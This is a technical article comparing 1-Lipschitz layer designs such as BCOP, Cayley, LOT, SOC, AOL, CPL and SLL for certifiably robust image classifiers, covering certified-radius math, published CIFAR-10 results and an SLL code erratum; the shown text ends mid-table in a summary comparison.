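# Comparing 1-Lipschitz layer types on speed, memory and certified accuracy

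## What a 1-Lipschitz network guarantees and why published scores do not rank the layers

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is one whose output never changes by more than its input does. Researchers build such networks mainly to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network picks the wrong class. Because of this limit, if one class scores clearly higher than the others, no sufficiently small alteration can change the network's choice, and the scores can be used to calculate how small is sufficient.

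Other defences with guarantees need more computation. Formal verification means trying to prove that no alteration of an image up to a given size changes the class a trained network assigns it. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that this problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the image. It can require up to 100,000 evaluations of the network for a single image, according to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one ordinary forward pass, and its guarantee is unconditional.

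The difficulty moves to designing layers that stay within the limit and can still learn. Layers such as BCOP, Cayley, SOC, AOL, LOT, CPL and SLL all do this, in quite different ways. The papers that introduced them mostly reported higher scores than earlier papers, but it is much less clear whether the layers account for the improvement.

### From the Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

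$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-y\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The distance is the l2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixel values or scores. A 1-Lipschitz layer has a constant of at most 1. For a linear layer, and a convolution is a linear layer, the constant equals the spectral norm of the weight matrix: its largest singular value, or the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Biases play no part, since they shift both outputs equally.

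If one layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, together they stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. The same rule gives a bound for an ordinary trained network, but that bound is usually far too large. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) found that their bound for a normally trained network was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. When they built the bound into the training loss, the ratio fell to about 1.4. Fixing every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 from the start takes this approach further.

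What turns this into a guarantee is the margin, the score of the true class $t$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M(x) = f_t(x) - \max_{j\neq t} f_j(x).$$

Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ of the image shifts the vector of scores by $\Delta$. Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, $\|\Delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$. The lead of the true class over a rival $j$ changes by $\Delta_t-\Delta_j$, so the worst case is a true-class score that falls while the rival's rises. Each score alone could move by as much as $\|\delta\|_2$, which would suggest a loss of $2\|\delta\|_2$. But both cannot do so at once, since $\Delta_t^2+\Delta_j^2$ may not exceed $\|\delta\|_2^2$. Under that limit the combined movement is greatest when the two are equal in size, each $\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$, and it then comes to $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2$. The same argument covers every rival, so

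$$M(x+\delta) \ge M(x) - \sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

and the prediction cannot change as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < M(x)/\sqrt2$. That quotient is the certified radius of a correct prediction. For a network with constant $L$ one divides by $L$ as well.

Most papers in this field report results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, first. To be certified at that radius, a correct prediction needs a margin of about 0.141 × 1.414 ≈ 0.20. A correct prediction with a margin of 0.30 has a certified radius of 0.30/1.414 ≈ 0.21, so it is certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255, which requires a margin of about 0.40.

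Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. At radius zero it is the ordinary, "clean" accuracy. At any other radius it is a lower bound on the network's true robustness, because the certified radius can understate how large a perturbation the network withstands. In one of the networks that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for large margins, the smallest harmful perturbation that an attack could find was typically 1.7 times the certified radius. Brau and colleagues add that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies an image with high confidence, it may provably misclassify every image within the certified radius too, so CRA counts only correct predictions.

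### Why MaxMin replaced ReLU

The activation functions between the linear layers must also be 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, the usual choice, meets this condition, but it sets negative values to zero and so can shrink the gradient. This makes a large margin harder to reach, because a large margin requires scores that change about as fast as the constraint permits. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a network has weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, an element-wise, monotonic, 1-Lipschitz activation such as ReLU, and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, then it is linear. Such a network therefore cannot represent even the absolute value function.

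Their remedy was MaxMin, which takes the channels in pairs and sorts the two values in each pair. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient exactly, but it is not linear because the rearrangement depends on the input. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) extended gradient preservation from fully connected networks to convolutional ones, and MaxMin became the common choice. The case against ReLU applies to plain stacks of layers, though. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its own input, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output using ReLU inside the blocks. For plain networks, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes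 a more expressive replacement for MaxMin.

### The datasets and the usual radii

Five image datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 × 64 pixels. Imagenette has ten classes, which its maker chose to be easy to tell apart. Its images are much larger, and Prach and colleagues used crops of 256 × 256. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is the hardest. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a paper on scaling Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, weak results on ImageNet are the main criticism of Lipschitz-based certification.

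The radii are usually 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An image file stores each colour value in 255 steps, so a perturbation of size 36/255 could change one value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each, which is over two fifths of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. On Imagenette, the same perturbation is equivalent to changing only about 1% of the pixels by one step, and Prach and colleagues kept the radius there only for consistency. A score at 36/255 therefore means something different on each dataset. Papers on randomized smoothing generally report radius 1 instead, which requires a margin of 1.41 on a 1-Lipschitz network.

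### What the published records leave open

The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach et al.) lists the published CIFAR-10 results from oldest to newest. Scores are percentages, and a dash marks a radius with no listed score.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP Large | 2M | 72.1 | 58.2 | – | – | no |
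| Cayley KW-Large | 2M | 75.3 | 59.1 | – | – | no |
| SOC LipNet-25 | 24M | 76.4 | 61.9 | – | – | no |
| AOL Large | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | no |
| LOT LipNet-25 | 27M | 76.8 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 37.3 | no |
| SOC LipNet-15 + CRC | 21M | 79.4 | 67.0 | 52.6 | 38.3 | no |
| CPL XL | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | no |
| SLL X-Large | 236M | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | no |
| LOT + DDPM | 5M | 81.4 | 69.1 | – | – | yes |
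| GloRo LiResNet + DDPM | 49M | 82.1 | 70.1 | – | – | yes |
| Cholesky LiResNet + EDM | 49M | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 | yes |

The scores in the 36/255 column do not rank the layers, because the networks differ in size. BCOP has the lowest score, but its network has 2 million parameters, while SLL's has 236 million. Size alone can change the score by about two points. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SLL, lists a Cayley network of 21 million parameters at 61.4, which is 2.3 points above the small one in the table. Its SLL networks gain 2.0 points between 41 and 236 million parameters. These changes are larger than the differences between AOL, LOT and CPL, which score within half a point of each other with networks of 27 to 236 million parameters.

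Even the order of two fixed networks depends on which column is compared. CPL XL's CRA is 0.4 points above AOL Large's at 36/255 but 16 points below it at 108/255, while its clean accuracy is almost 7 points higher. The loss function can cause part of such a pattern. Araujo and colleagues trained the same SLL X-Large network with three values of the offset, a fixed amount that the loss subtracts from the true-class score during training to push the network towards larger margins. Doubling the offset from its lowest value lowered clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6% and raised CRA at radius 1 from 16.3% to 29.6%, but changed CRA at 36/255 by only about a point. A coding fault, described below, affected the certified figures in these runs, so their exact levels are unreliable.

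The table lists SOC twice, at 61.9 and 67.0, and the higher score belongs to the smaller network. One difference is that the smaller network uses CRC, a technique from *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022). CRC replaces the last linear layer with a small network that has one hidden layer, certifies that part with a separate method based on curvature, and trains it against adversarial perturbations. It raised certified accuracy by about 3 points across the architectures the paper tested on CIFAR-10. The later of the two LOT entries scores 4.7 points more than the earlier one with less than a fifth of the parameters, but it also used extra training images from a diffusion model, as did the two entries below it.

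Training length also varies. Araujo and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and at 105 seconds per epoch their largest network would have taken about 29 hours. The original papers don't always provide a controlled comparison either. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues introduced CPL in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). They wrote that their layers differed too much from SOC and Cayley to use the same architectures. They retrained some rival networks but copied the scores for an improved version of SOC, whose code was not yet public, from its paper. Papers also label the same scores differently. Hu and colleagues list scores under plain SOC-20 that Araujo and colleagues list under SOC+, a variant with additional techniques. The score at 108/255 is 36.0 in that set, but Araujo and colleagues list 30.3 for plain SOC.

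The CRA of SLL X-Large at 36/255 is 65.8 in the appendix by Prach and colleagues but 64.8 in *LipNeXt*. The cause is an error in the original code, which Araujo and colleagues describe in an erratum of October 2023. An SLL layer divides by a bound that it computes from its weights and from ratios $q_j/q_i$ of learned positive numbers. To avoid division by zero, the code used $q_j/(q_i+10^{-6})$. This makes the bound slightly too small, or about half its proper size for a unit whose $q_i$ has shrunk to about $10^{-6}$. The layer therefore divides by too little, and the proof that it is 1-Lipschitz no longer applies. Kai Hu, later the first author of *LipNeXt*, alerted Araujo and colleagues to the problem. They tried two repairs, which gave nearly identical results; the figures below are for the one that *LipNeXt* cites.

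| CIFAR-10 | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 | CRA 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large, original | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL X-Large, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |

The original network beat AOL Large at every radius. The corrected one is ahead only at 36/255, by less than a point and with 100 million more parameters. The clean accuracy did not change, so ordinary test results would not have revealed the fault. The appendix by Prach and colleagues still used the old figures in 2024, after the erratum.

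Record scores therefore depend on the layer, but also on the network's size, loss, final layer, training data and training time, and occasionally on a bug in the code. Someone choosing a layer needs to know how much time and memory it uses, in training and at inference, and how much certified accuracy it adds when everything else stays fixed.

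## How each layer type keeps its Lipschitz constant at one

In almost all of these layers, the optimizer adjusts unconstrained parameters, and a fixed formula turns any values they take into weights that satisfy the Lipschitz limit. This computation is the layer's parameter transformation. It does not depend on the image, so after training one can usually run it once and cache the result. The layer's input transformation, the work it does on each image, must still run at inference.

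An orthogonal layer preserves length exactly because all its singular values are 1. The other types only guarantee that the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. This is easier to achieve, but it lets part of the signal shrink as it passes through the network.

### Why convolutions are harder than dense layers

A dense layer multiplies its input by a single weight matrix, so the limit applies directly to that matrix. A convolution is also linear, but its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the full matrix that acts on the whole image, not of the kernel. The layer slides the kernel across the image and reuses the same weights at every position, so the full matrix is mostly zeros, with the kernel's entries repeated along its diagonals. With 64 channels and an image of 32 × 32 pixels, a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 entries, while the full matrix has 65,536 rows and as many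 columns, or over four billion entries.

Limiting the kernel's norm to one does not keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at one. For example, the kernel (0.71, 0.71) has length about 1 as a vector. If it is applied to a one-dimensional, single-channel signal with the same value $v$ everywhere, every output is about $1.41v$, so the layer stretches the signal by a factor of √2. This happens because the kernel's positions overlap, so each input value contributes to two outputs. Dividing the kernel by a worst-case constant would prevent this, but Li and colleagues point out that such bounds can be loose, which biases the layer towards convolutions that shrink their input.

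Designers avoid the problem in two main ways. They either build a small kernel that guarantees the full matrix has the required property, or apply a Fourier transform, which splits the full matrix into many small ones.

### Kernels composed of small orthogonal blocks: BCOP and AOC

BCOP (Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization), introduced by Li and colleagues, builds its kernel from simple orthogonal pieces. Each piece is a kernel two pixels wide, $[P \;\; I-P]$, where $P$ is a projector, a symmetric matrix with $P^2=P$. A projector keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest. At each position, the kernel adds the $P$ part of one pixel's channel values to the $I-P$ part of its neighbour's. If $P$ keeps the first of two channels, the kernel leaves that channel in place and shifts the second by one pixel. Every input value appears exactly once in the output,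 so the norm stays the same. With a learned $P$, the parts that stay and shift need not line up with individual channels.

Two convolutions in a row amount to a single convolution, and an operation known as block convolution, written □, computes its kernel. Kernels of width $a$ and $b$ combine into one of width $a+b-1$. BCOP takes an orthogonal 1 × 1 kernel $H$ and combines it with $k-1$ vertical and $k-1$ horizontal pieces:

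$$K = H \;\square\; \begin{bmatrix}P_1\\ I-P_1\end{bmatrix} \square\; [\,Q_1 \;\; I-Q_1\,] \;\square\; \cdots$$

The resulting $k\times k$ kernel requires $2k-1$ parameter matrices. A 3 × 3 kernel requires five, one for $H$ and one for each of the four projectors. To get a projector, BCOP makes the columns of a parameter matrix $R$ orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and then computes $P=RR^\top$.

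The orthogonalization uses the Björck–Bowie algorithm, which starts from a matrix with spectral norm at most 1 and repeats the step $W \leftarrow \tfrac32 W - \tfrac12 WW^\top W$. Each step changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, reports that 12 to 25 steps are enough in practice.

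Projectors also make training harder. The rank of a projector is a whole number, so gradient descent, which moves in small steps, cannot change it. The orthogonal convolutions therefore form disconnected components, and training stays in the one where it began. Li and colleagues prove that 2 × 2 kernels with $n$ channels have at least $2(n+1)^2$ components, which is 8,450 for 64 channels. BCOP therefore fixes the rank of every projector at half the number of channels. Doubling the number of channels lets this one component contain every convolution that the construction could have produced with the original number, but requires four times as many parameters. BCOP still does not cover all two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions, and Li and colleagues give an example it cannot produce.

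Once the finished kernel is cached after training, the layer runs as an ordinary convolution. It has no skip term, meaning it does not add its input to its output.

AOC (Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution) extends BCOP to strided convolutions, which apply the kernel only at every $s$-th position and so reduce the size of the image. Most orthogonal layers have to imitate a stride. They rearrange each patch of $s\times s$ pixels into extra channels and then apply an ordinary convolution, which needs $s^2$ times as many parameters. Boissin, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, avoid this by using a special case in which constraining the kernel is enough. When an $s\times s$ kernel moves in steps of $s$, its positions do not overlap. One can then reshape the kernel into a matrix and orthogonalize it, and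 the whole convolution is orthogonal. AOC combines a strided kernel of this kind with a BCOP kernel of width $k+1-s$:

$$K_{\text{AOC}} = K_{\text{strided}} \;\square\; K_{\text{BCOP}} .$$

For a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2, both parts are 2 × 2. A tall matrix can have orthonormal columns and a wide one can have orthonormal rows, but the product of a tall one and a wide one is not orthogonal in general. AOC therefore chooses the number of channels between the two parts so that both have orthonormal columns or both have orthonormal rows.

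The construction also covers grouped, dilated and transposed convolutions, which many modern image networks use. It does not extend the range of functions that BCOP can express. Like BCOP, it produces an ordinary, cacheable kernel, and it has no skip term.

Any orthogonal layer whose output has fewer values than its input must discard some directions, so it cannot preserve the length of every vector. It still never increases the distance between two vectors.

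### One matrix per frequency: Cayley, LOT and BRO

The Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In this form, a convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying a vector with one entry per channel by a small matrix of complex numbers. With $c$ channels and an image of 32 × 32 pixels, there are 1,024 such matrices of size $c\times c$. The transform preserves length, given suitable scaling, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all the small matrices are unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. Any method for constructing orthogonal dense matrices therefore works for convolutions too, with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose.

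The layer applies a Fourier transform to the kernel and the image, orthogonalizes the kernel's matrix at each frequency, multiplies the transformed image by these matrices, and applies the inverse transform to the result. According to Brau and colleagues, it does not return to an ordinary kernel after training because the constrained kernel would generally be as large as the image. One can cache the orthogonalized matrices, but each image still has to go through a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer.

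The three layers of this type differ in how they orthogonalize a matrix. The earliest is the Cayley layer, from Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*. It subtracts the transpose of the parameter matrix $\theta$ from $\theta$ itself, which gives a skew-symmetric matrix $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, one with $A^\top=-A$. It then computes

$$Q = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

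The eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary numbers $i\lambda$. The formula turns each into $(1-i\lambda)/(1+i\lambda)$, which has absolute value 1, so $Q$ is orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter also prove that the convolution is real, although the intermediate steps use complex numbers. The formula requires one matrix inversion per frequency and no iteration. It cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of exactly −1, because no finite $\lambda$ gives that value. The layer has no skip term.

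LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training), from Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, starts from an unrestricted matrix $V$ and computes

$$Q = (VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,V .$$

This sets all the singular values of $V$ to 1 and leaves its singular directions alone. To find the inverse square root of $B=VV^\top$, LOT uses Newton's method. It sets $Y_0=B$ and $Z_0=I$, after scaling $V$ so that $B$ is close enough to the identity, and repeats

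$$Y_{i+1}=\tfrac12 Y_i(3I-Z_iY_i),\qquad Z_{i+1}=\tfrac12(3I-Z_iY_i)Z_i .$$

$Z_i$ converges to $B^{-1/2}$. The implementation that Prach and colleagues describe runs ten iterations. If $V$ is orthogonal, the formula returns it unchanged, so LOT can represent any orthogonal convolution. Multiplying $V$ by a constant does not change the result.

Xu and colleagues found deep LOT networks difficult to train, so they initialized most layers as the identity and averaged each intermediate layer's output with its input, $y=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12f(x)$. This skip connection is separate from the layer's own formula. After training, they recomputed the matrices once at higher numerical precision and cached them.

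BRO (block reflector orthogonal) layers need neither Newton's method nor a full-sized inverse. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, take a parameter matrix $V$ with $m$ rows and a smaller number $n$ of columns and compute

$$W = I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

The matrix $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects onto the space that the columns of $V$ span. Subtracting it twice from the identity reverses the part of the input in that space and leaves the rest unchanged, so $W$ is a reflection. With the single column $V=(1,1)^\top$, it sends (3, 1) to (−1, −3), a vector of the same length. In general, $W$ has $n$ eigenvalues of −1 and $m-n$ eigenvalues of 1. The matrix to invert, $V^\top V$, is only $n\times n$. The number of columns has to stay below $m$, because if $V$ were square and invertible, $W$ would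 be $-I$ whatever the parameters were and the layer could learn nothing.

A single BRO layer can produce only reflections, which are a small subset of the orthogonal matrices, so Lai and colleagues rely on stacking layers to make up for this. The identity in the formula is part of a linear map, not a skip connection in the usual sense. One can cache $W$ at every frequency.

A convolution computed through the Fourier transform wraps around the edges of the image, so pixels on the left border affect those on the right. LOT and BRO reduce this effect by surrounding the image with zeros and usually cutting the border off afterwards. Cutting can remove a little of the signal, in which case the layer preserves length only approximately. The layer is still 1-Lipschitz, because neither adding zeros nor removing values increases a distance.

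### SOC and Cholesky

SOC (Skew Orthogonal Convolution) also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, but it avoids the Fourier transform. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, show how to obtain a convolution whose full matrix is skew-symmetric. They take any kernel $M$ of odd width, flip it horizontally and vertically, exchange its input and output channels, and subtract the result from $M$. In one dimension with one channel, the kernel $(a,b,c)$ becomes $(a-c,\,0,\,c-a)$. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, because it turns each imaginary eigenvalue $i\lambda$ into $e^{i\lambda}$, which has absolute value 1. Applied to an image $x$, the exponential of the new kernel $L$ is

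$$\exp(L)(x)=x+L\star x+\frac{L\star L\star x}{2!}+\frac{L\star L\star L\star x}{3!}+\cdots$$

where ⋆ denotes convolution. In the version that Prach and colleagues describe, the layer first rescales $L$ to a spectral norm of 1. It then computes the first 5 terms during training and 12 at inference, which leaves a small truncation error. Each further term applies the kernel once more, so the layer draws on a larger area of the image than the kernel's own width.

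Because the rescaling keeps the spectral norm at or below 1, the exponential can turn no vector by more than one radian, or about 57 degrees. Xu and colleagues similarly object that small parameters pull the layer towards the identity, which biases the set of convolutions it can learn. They also note that in the dense case the exponential only reaches orthogonal matrices with determinant +1, so it cannot represent a single reflection.

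The series begins with $x$, so SOC has a kind of skip term, though it is part of a linear map. Sources differ on whether the weights can be cached. Brau and colleagues write that caching is impossible because the layer recomputes the series for each input, which is true of the original code. Boissin and colleagues instead use block convolution to sum the powers of the kernel into one larger kernel, which they can store and apply in a single convolution. The speed gain is limited because convolution software is optimised for small kernels, but the layer no longer has to store an intermediate image for every term during training.

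Cholesky orthogonalization applies only to dense layers. From a parameter matrix $\theta$ it forms $\theta\theta^\top$, adding a tiny multiple of the identity for numerical safety. It factors the result as $LL^\top$ with $L$ lower triangular, and computes

$$W=L^{-1}\theta .$$

Ignoring the tiny addition, $WW^\top=L^{-1}\theta\theta^\top L^{-\top}=I$. In effect, the method goes through the rows in order, removes each row's overlap with the earlier ones, and scales the result to length 1. Numerical libraries do this very quickly. The weights can be cached, and the formula has no skip term. The "Cholesky LiResNet" among the published CIFAR-10 records is named after this method, but a network with convolutions needs another way to control their Lipschitz constants.

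### AOL: rescaling instead of orthogonalizing

Computing an exact spectral norm takes iteration. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, replace it with a bound that they can write down directly. For any parameter matrix $P$, an almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) uses the weights $W=PD$, where $D$ is diagonal with the entries

$$D_{ii}=\Big(\sum_j \big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

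The entries of $P^\top P$ are the inner products of the columns of $P$, so each column's factor depends on its length and its inner products with the other columns.

A small example shows the effect. Let

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^\top P=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $P^\top P$ adds up to 9, so both factors are $1/\sqrt9=1/3$ and $W=P/3$. The singular values of $P$ are 3 and 1, and those of $W$ are 1 and 1/3. The layer preserves the length of the vector (1, 1) but shrinks (1, −1) to a third. Now change the sign of the upper right entry:

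$$P=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^\top P=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are now perpendicular, and the same rule gives factors of $1/\sqrt5$. The resulting $W$ is exactly orthogonal, with both singular values equal to 1.

The proof takes two steps. For any symmetric matrix $M$ and vector $w$, the inequality $2|w_iw_j|\le w_i^2+w_j^2$ gives

$$w^\top Mw\;\le\;\sum_i\Big(\sum_j|M_{ij}|\Big)w_i^2 .$$

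Setting $M=P^\top P$ and $w=Dv$ turns the left side into $\|PDv\|_2^2$. On the right, $D_{ii}^2$ cancels each bracket and leaves $\|v\|_2^2$, so $W$ never makes a vector longer. The bound is not always tight. If the three columns of $P$ each have squared length 2 and their inner products are 1, 1 and −1, the largest singular value of $W$ is 0.87, and the layer shrinks every input.

The formula does not require $P$ to have perpendicular columns. Prach and Lampert argue that training favours them anyway, because overlapping columns reduce the network's range of outputs and so raise the loss. This is why the layer is called "almost-orthogonal".

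For a convolution, the same argument applied to the full matrix gives one factor per input channel. The layer computes each factor from the overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel, so the calculation does not involve the image. One can multiply the factors into the kernel after training, which leaves an ordinary convolution without a skip term.

### Layers with the activation inside: CPL, SLL and Sandwich

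The layers so far are linear, and the activation follows separately. Three others include the activation $\sigma$ in the formula, and two of these have a genuine skip term. The simplest is the convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues:

$$z = x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, and $W$ can be any dense matrix or convolution. The formula is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, and such a step never moves two points further apart if it is short enough. One can also see this from the slopes. If $S$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\sigma$, which lie between 0 and 1, a small change in $x$ passes through the matrix

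$$I-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top SW .$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top SW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the whole matrix lie between −1 and 1.

The layer shortens a change in any direction whose factor is strictly between −1 and 1. If $W$ has a single row, the layer either leaves a small change alone or reflects it, which preserves its length. With more rows and all units active, the layer multiplies a change along a direction with singular value $\sigma_i$ by $1-2\sigma_i^2/\|W\|_2^2$. If that singular value is 0.71 times the largest, the factor is about zero and the layer removes nearly all of the change. Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower certified accuracy, because a network whose output changes more slowly than its assumed Lipschitz constant allows gets certificates that understate its robustness.

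CPL needs the spectral norm itself, which it estimates with the power method. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by $W^\top$ and rescales it to length 1, which turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. The factor by which $W$ stretches the vector approaches the spectral norm from below. Meunier and colleagues run one iteration per training step, starting from the previous step's vector because the weights change slowly. Before evaluation, they run 100 iterations and cache the norm. Even with the norm cached, the layer applies both $W$ and $W^\top$ to every image.

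SLL, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer of Araujo and colleagues, replaces CPL's single divisor with a separate one for each row of $W$:

$$z=x-2W^\top T^{-1}\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad T_{ii}=\sum_j\big|WW^\top\big|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

The $q_i$ are the learned positive numbers whose ratios caused the coding fault described earlier. If they are all equal, $T$ contains the same row sums as AOL. Learning them lets the layer tighten the bound for some units while loosening it for others. The layer needs no power method. SDP stands for semidefinite programming, which deals with conditions on the eigenvalues of matrices. The condition here is that $T-WW^\top$ has no negative eigenvalue. This keeps the eigenvalues of $W^\top T^{-1}SW$ between 0 and 1, so the argument for CPL applies here too.

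Araujo and colleagues show that a condition of this form also underlies spectral normalization, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL. For example, setting $T=\|W\|_2^2\,I$ turns SLL into CPL. Like CPL, SLL has a skip term and does not preserve length exactly. An implementation can cache SLL's divisors but must still compute two convolutions per image. CPL and SLL already contain an activation and could form a network on their own, but Prach and colleagues got better results in preliminary experiments when they alternated them with MaxMin.

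The Sandwich layer places the activation between two weight matrices and has no skip term. It builds on Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, who looked for a better bound on existing networks than the product of the spectral norms. For a network $W_1\sigma(W_0x+b_0)+b_1$ whose activation has slopes between 0 and 1, their condition is

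$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I & W_0^\top T\\ TW_0 & W_1^\top W_1-2T\end{pmatrix}\preceq 0$$

for some diagonal matrix $T$ with no negative entries, where $\preceq0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. If this holds, the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt\rho$. The condition covers both weight matrices and the activation at once, but checking it for a given network means solving an optimization problem.

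Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, turned the problem around and found a formula whose weights always satisfy the condition. It applies an extended Cayley transform to the free parameters to obtain two matrices with $AA^\top+BB^\top=I$, and the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\right),$$

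where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of learned positive scales. Inserting these weights with $T=\Psi^2$ satisfies the condition for $\rho=1$. The case of a single hidden unit shows why. $A$ and $B$ are then two numbers with $a^2+b^2=1$, the scale cancels, and the slope of the layer is at most $2|ab|$, which cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only when $a$ and $b$ are equal in size. The two matrices can therefore share the limit between them, whereas separate constraints would hold each to a norm of 1.

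Wang and Manchester prove that their construction is complete, meaning that it can represent every network that satisfies the condition of Fazlyab and colleagues. A Sandwich layer does not preserve length in general. Its convolutional version applies the Cayley transform at each frequency but must return to pixel values for the activation, so each image goes through two pairs of Fourier transforms. One can cache $A$ and $B$. Boissin and colleagues propose avoiding the Fourier transforms by splitting a single AOC kernel into $A$ and $B$.

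### Penalties on an estimated norm

Some networks do not constrain all their layers. LiResNet, the residual design behind two of the published CIFAR-10 records, comes from a line of work that controls the Lipschitz constant through the loss. According to Lai and colleagues, training estimates the norm of each layer with the power method and discourages large values. The product of the norms gives a bound $L$ for the whole network. GloRo uses this bound in its loss to enlarge the margin between the true class and its closest rival. EMMA, a later method for LiResNet, raises the scores of all the wrong classes before computing the loss, by amounts that it adjusts during training. The network can then reach a low loss only if its margins are large compared with $L$.

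Such a network is not 1-Lipschitz by construction, so its guarantee depends on how accurately the norms are computed after training. The weights need no transformation and do not preserve length. $L$ can be cached. The skip term comes from LiResNet's residual blocks.

An older kind of penalty pushes $W^\top W$ towards the identity. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty alone is exactly one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm. However, only a few steps are practical after each weight update, so the matrices are only close to orthogonal and the penalty does not by itself guarantee a Lipschitz constant of one. LipNeXt instead uses an optimizer that keeps its matrices orthogonal throughout training.

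### The layer types side by side

In the table, "yes" under length applies to layers with equally large inputs and outputs.

| Layer | How it meets the limit | Preserves length exactly | Skip term | Cached after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | kernel composed of orthogonal blocks | yes | no | kernel |
| AOC | BCOP kernel combined with a strided one | yes | no | kernel |
| Cayley | Cayley transform at each frequency | yes | no | matrices; Fourier transforms remain |
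| LOT | inverse square root at each frequency | yes, except for cut borders | only around the layer | matrices; Fourier transforms remain |
| BRO | low-rank reflection at each frequency | yes, except for cut borders | only as part of the linear map | matrices; Fourier transforms remain |
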